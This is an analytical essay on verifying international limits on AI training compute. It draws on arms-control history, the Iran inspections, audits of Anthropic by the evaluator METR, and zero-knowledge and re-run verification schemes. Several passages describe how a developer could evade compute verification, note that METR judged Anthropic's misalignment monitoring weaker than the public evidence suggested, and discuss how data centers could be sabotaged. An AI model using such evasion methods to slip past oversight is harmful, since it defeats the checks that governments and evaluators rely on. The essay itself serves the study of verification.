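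The Cold War offers a more hopeful case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, American officials designed a sensor that could check missiles as they left a factory and show whether they were of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union came to see the risk from inspections as mild, and they signed the treaty in 1987, although they knew that some violations could go undetected.

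Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this figure does not show how often the trade-off prevented a deal. Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure to reach deals. Coe and Vaynman respond that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because the monitoring they demand would reveal too much about the other side.

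### The "dead zone" for arms control

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the same reasoning to AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They are pessimistic about inspecting AI because of its distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they learn more about things they didn't come to inspect.

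| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for a deal | Warships: states rely on spying or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states can tolerate intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites, AI: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, inspections detailed enough to detect a violation also reveal more than states will accept. Software that plans a company's deliveries can also plan an army's, so an inspector would need access to the code. Similar code may run in weapons, banks and factories.

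Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to stop trying to limit AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable, for example by requiring it to carry digital watermarks or run on special chips or isolated networks. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI.

This would be of little help to a developer under threat of sabotage, because the rival fears what a very capable model could do, and a company could build such a model without a military customer. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel can work only if secret leads are short, cheating brings limited gains, and the first state to build AGI cannot eliminate its adversaries. Hendrycks and colleagues base the threat of sabotage on roughly the opposite assumptions.

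*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that the dead zone would include superintelligence. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from ordinary civilian AI and have few links to the rest of the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. This is plausible for a secluded government project, but less so for a company that trains its largest models and serves its customers from the same pool of chips.

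A threshold based on training compute applies to civilian and military models alike, so an inspector doesn't have to tell them apart. The inspector still has to distinguish training from everything else the chips do, and some of the chips' work may be secret.

### Better analysis, better spying

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI data centers somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are easy to find because they are big, expensive and use a lot of power, but one site may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it.

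In this scenario, better monitoring can make agreement harder. A series of simple attestations about chip use could show how often a company runs experiments. If the rival combined these with satellite images, power consumption and hiring data, it might work out when the next model was due. It could also store the data and reanalyze them years later with better AI. A state that expects this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less sure of its compliance. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then point to the uncertainty and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

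Some of the same data would help a saboteur. For instance, records of chip failures would show how many breakdowns are normal at a site, and therefore how many an attacker could cause without arousing suspicion. A hostile rival could also use an advance declaration to decide when and where to strike. Daley assumes that both sides want warning more than they want to attack, and admits that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

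Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is to make the evidence of compliance separable from everything else, both technically and in how the inspecting body works. The developer should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not meet this standard. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

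No technical method can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

Daley's feedback loop is based on history and strategic reasoning, because there is no AI agreement to test it on. Its weakest step is probably the assumption that each gain in analysis helps spies as much as inspectors. The missile factory sensor helped inspectors a great deal and spies very little, because its designers had limited in advance what it could show.

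### Iran and its inspectors

Iran claims that its inspectors helped an attacker in the most direct way, by giving information to Israel.

In its last reports before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA said that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and had not explained nuclear material found at undeclared sites. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing a day later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in the following days that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

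IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025) lists four buildings hit at Esfahan on the first day, including a uranium conversion facility and a plant making reactor fuel. World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites* reports Grossi telling the board that Israel also destroyed an electrical substation, the main power supply building and the backup generators at Natanz. An attacker could disable a data center in much the same way.

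An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on facilities, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that the first nuclear site Israel hit was a fuel plant in Tehran that only the IAEA had known about, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025). Iran's intelligence minister instead claimed that Israel had spied on the agency itself, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*.

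Iran has said it holds documents proving collusion, but nobody outside Iran appears to have confirmed this. The Jerusalem Post interpreted an early release of material as an attempt to discredit Grossi when Iran was about to face censure. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* noted that outsiders could not verify the claims in a later release. Eslami repeated the accusation in November 2026, and the IAEA did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

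Israel also had other ways to find its targets. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002, and in 2018 Israeli agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive out of the country. The bombing of inspected sites is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

A developer has reason to worry even if every accusation is false, because an attacker could have benefited from inspection without a leak. The IAEA's ordinary reports told governments what Iran had and where. Coe and Vaynman had noted that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to civilian nuclear plants but not to military bases, where they might have gathered targeting information. However, the civilian plants were also targets in 2025.

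Iran's case shows how an attack can end the inspections on which reassurance depends, though it is not an example of a rival attacking a state that had passed inspection, since the IAEA's board had just found Iran in breach. Iran International reported that Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation with the agency and that the inspectors left in early July. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Both campaigns began while Iran was negotiating with Washington, according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, and by June the IAEA was calling its lack of access a "proliferation concern". At the end of November, Iran was still refusing the agency's inspection demands, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

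### When vulnerability reassures

In the analysis so far, easy sabotage has been bad for the developer. It can also help the developer, because a rival that can still attack next year has less reason to attack today.

Suppose that the rival's suspicion is at the original 30% and there has been no inspection. If it waits, it expects to catch 80% of violators in time to stop them, again at a cost of 2. It loses 10 to the rest. Its expected loss from waiting is

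0.3 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.08

This is less than the rival would lose by striking now, so the rival holds back. If the developer starts moving its chips into a bunker that no later attack could reach, the expected loss returns to 3, and the rival has reason to strike before the bunker is finished.

A second chance for the rival to catch violators also helps a developer that has passed an inspection. If K has fallen to 0.7 but the rival can still catch 80% of violators later, it loses only 0.21 by waiting, so it leaves the developer alone. The inspectors' knowledge of the site is most dangerous when the rival thinks this is its last chance to use it.

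Protection against theft causes a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman write that adversaries will copy an American superintelligence project's work and keep pace if their spies can get in, but may turn to force if the spies are kept out. They add that extreme security would probably concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

A developer could try to protect its secrets while leaving its buildings exposed. It would secure the model weights but keep its power lines above ground, where the rival could see them and, if necessary, attack them. This would only partly work, because hackers need much the same access to corrupt a training run as to steal the weights. Good security would therefore block the quietest forms of sabotage and leave the rival with missiles, which are more likely to start a war. The rival might hesitate longer before attacking,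 but any attack would be worse.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also argues that the US government could not easily make American AI companies' sites vulnerable enough to reassure China, because there are many of them, they can stand in for one another, and most are privately owned. He recommends backup capacity and other forms of resilience partly because they do not threaten anyone. That is true in an ordinary military rivalry, but a rival that relies on sabotage to stop superintelligence would see backup data centers as a threat, because they could let development continue after an attack.

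### The case against any agreement

Some analysts conclude that the United States should not seek limits on AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect China to cheat while courts hold American companies to the rules. They also consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change for an inspector to find.

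Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that arms control has historically rewarded the less scrupulous side. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, and other powers knew but did nothing. The Soviet Union broke agreements that the United States kept. States willing to cheat also learned more from the treaties about the weapons they covered. Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China the inputs to advanced AI, including chips, the machines that make them and skilled staff. They cite estimates that such chokepoints could last five to ten years.

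The example of the legal brief counts against rules on how people use AI, but much less against a limit on training compute, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't depend on how the model is used later. Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspectors cannot check computing time either. Yet their policy requires governments to know where advanced chips go and who rents them. They admit that enforcement is imperfect, citing an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organizations that have sought to use such chips through cloud services. If governments can overcome these problems well enough to deny China chips, they should also be able to count many of the chips that an agreement would cover.

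The Treaty of Versailles is a poor example of failed verification. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. The failure Dodge and Hochberg describe happened because governments knew about violations and would not act, which is not the problem facing a state prepared to bomb data centers.

Denying China chips would not remove the threat of sabotage either, and might increase it, since a state that expects to fall permanently behind has more to gain from stopping the leader. Daley defends monitoring compute for now, but expects compute to become a worse guide as developers find ways to improve models without new training runs.

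The imbalance between open and closed societies is harder to address. Journalists, courts and employees would make it risky for an American company to give false evidence, and a Chinese company would face fewer such checks. The United States would therefore want more intrusive inspections in China than China would need in the United States. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a closed state also has more to lose from equally intrusive inspections, because they are more likely to uncover things it has kept secret.

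## What inspectors could learn about models and trade secrets

Inspectors checking a limit on training compute have to find out what the developer did with its chips, and much of the evidence is a trade secret.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most of the techniques they reviewed needed years of further research. They were still hopeful about verification, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data center and read the code don't need a special chip to verify what happened there. But this access exposes the developer's secrets to the inspectors.

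### What an inspector might request

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish reports on the chips a developer owns from reports on how it uses them. They consider ownership less sensitive, because a list of data centers is of little direct use to a competitor (a saboteur might value it more). Reports on use would contain the core of a company's intellectual property, including its model weights and algorithms.

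The first kind of report might be enough for a small developer. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that some developers use for training. Running nonstop, 500 of these chips would need at least 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who counted 500 chips, and was sure there were no others, could confirm for nearly four months that the developer had not reached that threshold, without seeing any code. A developer with 20,000 chips could reach it in about three days, so the inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing.

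Power meters show when chips are busy, but not what they are working on. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could recognize training from power records if a state was trying to disguise it. Inspectors might be able to do so if they could also see the code for a while and learn how much power each kind of work draws over time.

Inspectors could learn more from network records. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy a random sample of the traffic between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the work the developer declared. The taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key, and the traffic can include parts of the model and its training data.

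The developer also has to explain work unrelated to large training runs. In 90 days, 20,000 chips provide about 43 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^25 FLOP at top speed would take 1.4 million of them, or 3.2%. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the developer would have to account for nearly 97% of the chip-hours, including those spent on small experiments and answers to customers.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What else it reveals | Can the developer undo the loss? |
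|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most compute the developer could have used | Spending, suppliers, locations | Partly, as the list goes out of date |
| Power records | When the chips were busy | Timing of experiments and launches | Mostly, once the model is public |
| Network records | Whether many chips worked on one run | How the developer divides a model among chips; possibly pieces of weights and data | No |
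| Training logs | Model size, tokens and length of a declared run | Training settings, efficiency, failed experiments | No, but competitors may find the same methods anyway |
| Code | Whether the logs describe what really ran | Architecture and training methods | No |
| Training data | The number of tokens | Sources, filtering methods, personal information | No |
| Weights | Whether the declared run produced this model | The finished model | No, but newer models make the copy less valuable |
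| Customer records | Whether chips were serving customers | Customers' names, questions and documents | No, and the customers suffer too |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records leave anything out | Whatever staff let slip; who the key researchers are | No |

Records of failed experiments may be the most valuable part of the logs, since a competitor that knows about the failures can avoid repeating them. An inspector would need the logs, code, data and saved copies of the weights together to re-run part of a training run and check the result.

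Interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think governments could arrange them at short notice. They work because it is hard for a large group to keep up a lie. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. The two sides could protect secrets by agreeing on a narrow list of questions in advance. Interviews will become less effective if AI does more of the work and fewer people know about each run.

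Some checks protect secrets by restricting what the developer can do with its chips. Scher and Thiergart favor limits on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and groups of chips training it together would repeatedly have to exchange updates of about that size. An answer of a thousand tokens takes only a few kilobytes. The chips could therefore serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not the code. However, the developer could no longer switch these chips to training when demand from customers falls.

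### Learned methods, stolen weights and bugged equipment

A training method can be short enough for an inspector to remember, so searching inspectors' bags won't keep it from leaking. For example, the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data, or the schedule for changing a setting during training, might fit on one page. But a competitor that learns a method still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it, and might have discovered it within months anyway.

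An inspector couldn't memorize the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example but could carry them out on a memory stick. A developer can search inspectors as they leave and limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying the weights would take more than five months. A thief who succeeded would have a working model. An inspector with a login would be an insider, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no AI company yet had the security to stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders.

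Equipment that inspectors leave behind could also give them a way into the network. Baker and colleagues warn that a rival could build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into taps and sensors. They recommend that both sides use the same simple, published design, and that the developer keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take some apart.

These precautions are hard to apply on a large scale. The most accurate monitoring could require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. If a rival altered 10 out of 10,000 devices, a developer that took apart 100 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. Using one device per server rack would leave fewer to check, but the measurements would be less precise. A developer that finds a bugged device can remove it, but may not know what the rival has already copied or installed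 elsewhere.

Inspectors' computers are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. An international inspectorate with files on every leading developer would attract more capable attackers.

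Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a developer would lose through inspection, so the disclosure cost C in the earlier calculation has no measured value. The available figures are for equipment and labor. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion if the chips' security proved inadequate. Labor costs much less. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

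The price of the final training run gives a rough minimum for the value of stolen weights. The run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP described earlier takes 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $11 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out the experiments, data and salaries behind the model. The largest runs cost far more, and Belfield expected them to reach billions of dollars if trends continued.

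### The drug industry and biological weapons

Fear of losing trade secrets has helped defeat an inspection agreement before. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main trade association of US drug companies, opposed routine visits. Its members worried that inspectors would learn how they made their products or take away valuable microbes. A few cells on a swab can be enough to grow a company's production strain. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put business secrets and national security at risk without catching determined violators.

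The industry's opposition was only part of the reason. The European Union supported the protocol, although several of its members had large drug industries with secrets of their own. American officials were also protecting their country's biodefense programs.

Model weights resemble a production strain in that a copy is as good as the original. Biological inspectors may need to take a sample because the organism is the evidence, but inspectors checking training compute don't need to take away a copy of the weights.

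### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows international inspectors into private plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out around 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

American chemical companies supported this treaty. Their trade association helped develop and test the inspection rules, which gave the companies some control over what inspectors would see. The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States did not join, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside. The association estimated that these losses could reach $600 million a year. Belfield proposes a similar incentive for AI, under which only countries with certified oversight could import the most advanced chips.

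Managed access is the procedure for protecting secrets during an inspection. The inspectors and their hosts negotiate on site over what the inspectors may see and how. Under the treaty's rules for challenge inspections, which a member can request if it suspects another of cheating, the hosts may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
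- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only particular inspectors to parts of the site

Inspectors may leave without learning a product's recipe or what was on the computers. If the hosts withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

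Letting inspectors visit a random sample of a site can keep most of it private and still make cheating risky. If inspectors may enter 20 of a plant's 100 buildings, they have a 20% chance of entering the one building where a violation is taking place. If the violation needs five buildings, the chance that they enter at least one of them rises to 68%. A large training run similarly needs many racks of chips, so inspectors could find signs of it without visiting every rack.

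Member states can reject individual OPCW inspectors in advance. The OPCW classifies the information it receives, and its staff must keep secrets even after they leave the organization. But under the treaty, the organization is not liable if its staff leak something, so a company that loses a secret has little prospect of compensation from the OPCW.

Managed access would work well for counting chips in a data center, because staff could turn off the screens and let inspectors open racks chosen at random. It would work less well for logs and code, where the facts inspectors need are mixed with the secrets. Chemical inspectors can set their instruments to identify only listed substances. A training run above the threshold differs from a smaller one only in size, so it contains no comparable marker to detect. Trusted rooms and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts to reveal only the run's size.

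The chemical treaty's record also comes mostly from routine visits to cooperative plants. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. American law allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country. Those exceptions made the treaty easier for Washington to accept, but a rival that feared superintelligence would probably not grant them to an AI developer.

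### What METR saw at Anthropic

AI companies have so far used private evaluators instead of international inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such work.

At level 1, the most thorough practice Brundage and colleagues found in the industry, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, the researchers' near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and the researchers consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A rival that threatens sabotage suspects such deception, so an audit at level 1 or 2 would not resolve its main concern.

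The auditors would have access to staff, model internals, training processes, and records of how the company divides its compute. To limit leaks, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a nondisclosure agreement. AI could also summarize material too sensitive to share. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one.

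METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the hidden material can matter. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. Examples omitted from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it did neither.

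A similar gap appeared in November, this time close to a numerical limit. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

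In both cases the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume redactions are harmless. Even a small omission can change the conclusion about a developer near a threshold.

An evaluator with access can at least check some of this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by the company's models and examined five passages missing from the public version, four of which Anthropic had labeled as protecting intellectual property. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on newer evidence from elsewhere and called the report's own evidence inadequate.

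Outsiders have to trust the evaluator's account of what it saw. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that some redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing the secret. The chair of a British parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

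### Whether a rival would trust the intermediary

If Anthropic won't show this evidence to legislators in a friendly country, it is unlikely to show it to officials in Beijing, who would have to rely on the intermediary's verdict.

METR has some independence from the companies it evaluates. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models to carry it out. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. None of this would reassure Beijing, because American courts and security agencies have power over METR. American officials would similarly doubt a Chinese nonprofit that vouched for a Chinese developer.

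The earlier strike calculation, with the same test and a starting suspicion of 30%, can show how much distrust of the inspector the arrangement could survive. Suppose the rival sees some chance that the inspector is colluding with the developer and would pass it regardless of the evidence.

After a passed inspection, the rival holds back as long as it puts the chance that the inspector is corrupt below about 46%. A moderately worried government could therefore accept an inspector it thinks is only slightly more likely to be honest than corrupt. If the rival's loss from letting a violator continue were 100 instead of 10, even an honest inspector would need a better test, as in the discussion of Osirak. With a test that misses only 2% of violators, the rival would hold back only if it put the chance of corruption below about 2.6%. Beijing is unlikely to trust any American organization that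 much.

How much the rival must take on trust also depends on the type of verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so talk of auditing such risks is premature. An evaluator's verdict on them depends on judgments that outsiders can't check. Adding up training compute takes much less judgment. The rival could agree on the calculation method in advance, and would then mainly have to trust that the inspector had seen the real records.

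The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors to check each other's nuclear forces, so they needed no intermediary. Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the host country accompanied the inspectors throughout their visits. An international team, with the right to reject individual members as in the chemical treaty, could be easier for both sides to accept. The developer would still have to assume that anything the team read in its logs or code could reach the rival's government.

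## Trusted rooms and AI inspectors that release only a verdict

Several proposals prevent human inspectors from leaking the developer's secrets by never letting them see its records. The developer brings the records into a room or sealed machine that both sides have already checked. A fixed procedure examines the records there and releases only a verdict. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on this design since the 1990s, because an inspector who learned how a warhead is built could help another country build one.

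### Information barriers for warheads

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object, compares the result with agreed criteria and displays only whether the object passes. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to confirm that containers held plutonium from surplus weapons without learning anything about weapon design. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions that the device had to answer:

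- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

The host would place the container in a large box, where detectors would measure its gamma rays and neutrons. For each question, a green light would mean yes and a red light would mean no. If anyone opened the box during a secret measurement, the system would shut down.

The project ended before inspectors could use the device, while the three parties were still debating how each could trust it. If the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the Americans and Russians would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have had to check that they hadn't tampered with it. If the Americans and Russians had rejected the equipment, they might have kept it without explaining why. The parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together.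 American and Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the IAEA would still have had to make sure the device was genuine.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a simpler barrier that the two countries developed together from commercial parts. The barrier shows whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above a threshold. The team tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and then improved its accuracy. By 2015 it worked in the laboratory, but the team was still determining how to interpret its results for objects of unknown composition.

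### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An information barrier records the secret before hiding it, so a hidden transmitter or a software flaw could still leak it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed that the instruments never record the secret.

They explain the idea with marbles. Suppose Alice has two bags of 100 marbles and wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, which held, say, 637 marbles each. Bob counts 737 in both, so he knows that the bags match, but he can't work out how many marbles each bag held because he never saw how many were already in the buckets.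 If Alice had made one pair unequal to hide a mismatch, Bob would have had a nine in ten chance of checking that pair.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed this into a test for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. The bubbles form a picture rather like an X-ray. Suppose the beam would make 1,000 bubbles in each detector if nothing stood in the way.

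1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile. The host presents a second warhead and claims that it is identical.
2. In private, the host loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's picture. Where the warhead would let through enough neutrons for 300 bubbles, the host puts in 700 beforehand.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead.
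4. The host turns on the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads are identical, every detector shows about 1,000.
5. The two sides repeat the test with freshly loaded detectors.

A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors with the fake's negative. But half the time the inspector would put that set behind the real warhead, and the counts would be uneven. The host's chance of getting through five rounds would be 1/2^5, or about 3%. If the host is honest, the inspector sees only a count of 1,000 at every detector, plus random scatter of a known size. The inspector could have generated the same numbers at home without a warhead, and so learns nothing from them about the warhead's design.

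In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on steel and aluminum cubes under a cover. When the arrangement matched the reference, the counts in all seven detectors scattered around the expected total of about 1,200. The test clearly exposed three of four altered arrangements, but the result was borderline for the fourth, in which an aluminum cube had replaced a steel one.

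In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, point out practical weaknesses in the proposal. The test shows only that the objects are alike, so if the inspector can't trust the reference warhead, they might all be empty containers. A failed test also hurts an honest host, because uneven counts expose part of what the host loaded. If the beam never came on, the detectors would show the complete negative. Even a misalignment too small to notice in one test could reveal information over many.

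In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggested a precaution against such accidents. The inspector photographs the detectors but doesn't develop the film. The host then checks in private that the detectors reveal nothing secret, and hands them over. Afterwards, the inspector can develop the film, which serves as a commitment, to confirm that the host changed nothing in between.

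### Re-running parts of a training run

A limit on training compute is in one respect simpler to check, because the check requires no reference object. A machine in the room can add up the operations in the developer's records and compare the total with the limit. But the developer could bring false records.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to test a developer's claims about a training run, and later work on trusted rooms for AI has built on it. During training, the developer keeps a transcript containing the training code and settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The developer gives the inspector cryptographic commitments to all of these. Training is nearly repeatable, so anyone who starts from one checkpoint and uses the same data and settings should get weights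 close to those in the next. The inspector can therefore test a few segments of the run without repeating all of it.

1. The inspector picks segments from the list of commitments, without seeing what is in them.
2. The developer loads the checkpoints, data and code for those segments into a trusted cluster, a group of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage.
3. The cluster recalculates the digital fingerprints to confirm that these are the files the developer committed to.
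4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.
5. If all the results are close enough and the run obeys the agreed rules, the cluster outputs "pass". Otherwise it outputs "fail", and the two sides investigate.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector picks s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

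1 − (1 − f)^s

Shavit uses a formula of this kind to calculate how many chips to inspect, and it also applies to segments. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 459 of them gives a 99% chance of catching the developer.

If the developer divided the 4.4 million chip-hour run described earlier into 10,000 segments, repeating 459 of them would take about 200,000 chip-hours, or 4.6% of the original compute. On 1,000 chips, this would take just over eight days. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%. Shorter segments would reduce the overhead but require more checkpoints, and 10,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each already fill 10 petabytes.

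A developer that hides training compute may need to falsify less than 1% of the segments. It could leave a month of training out of the transcript and put the whole gap between two neighboring checkpoints. Only one segment in 10,000 would then be false, and 459 random samples would catch it 4.5% of the time. Shavit suggests that the developer may have to reveal how far apart neighboring checkpoints are, which would help the inspector decide where to look. An unusually large jump would reveal the gap. The developer could disguise the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but this would create more false segments for random sampling to find.

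A developer could also pass off a trained model as the random starting point of a new run, and so report one long run as several short ones. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to produce the starting weights with a known random-number generator, so that the inspector can reproduce them. Developers could also commit to the data and settings before training begins, when they don't yet know what weights will result. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, because much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at a task and doesn't exist in advance.

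Shavit's scheme is based on an earlier method that other researchers had already fooled, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting forged code and data as an unsolved problem.

### Who would build the room

Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". The developer must be sure that the room has no hidden transmitter, and the rival must be sure that the developer hasn't rigged the chips to output "pass". The Trilateral Initiative had the same problem with a much simpler machine.

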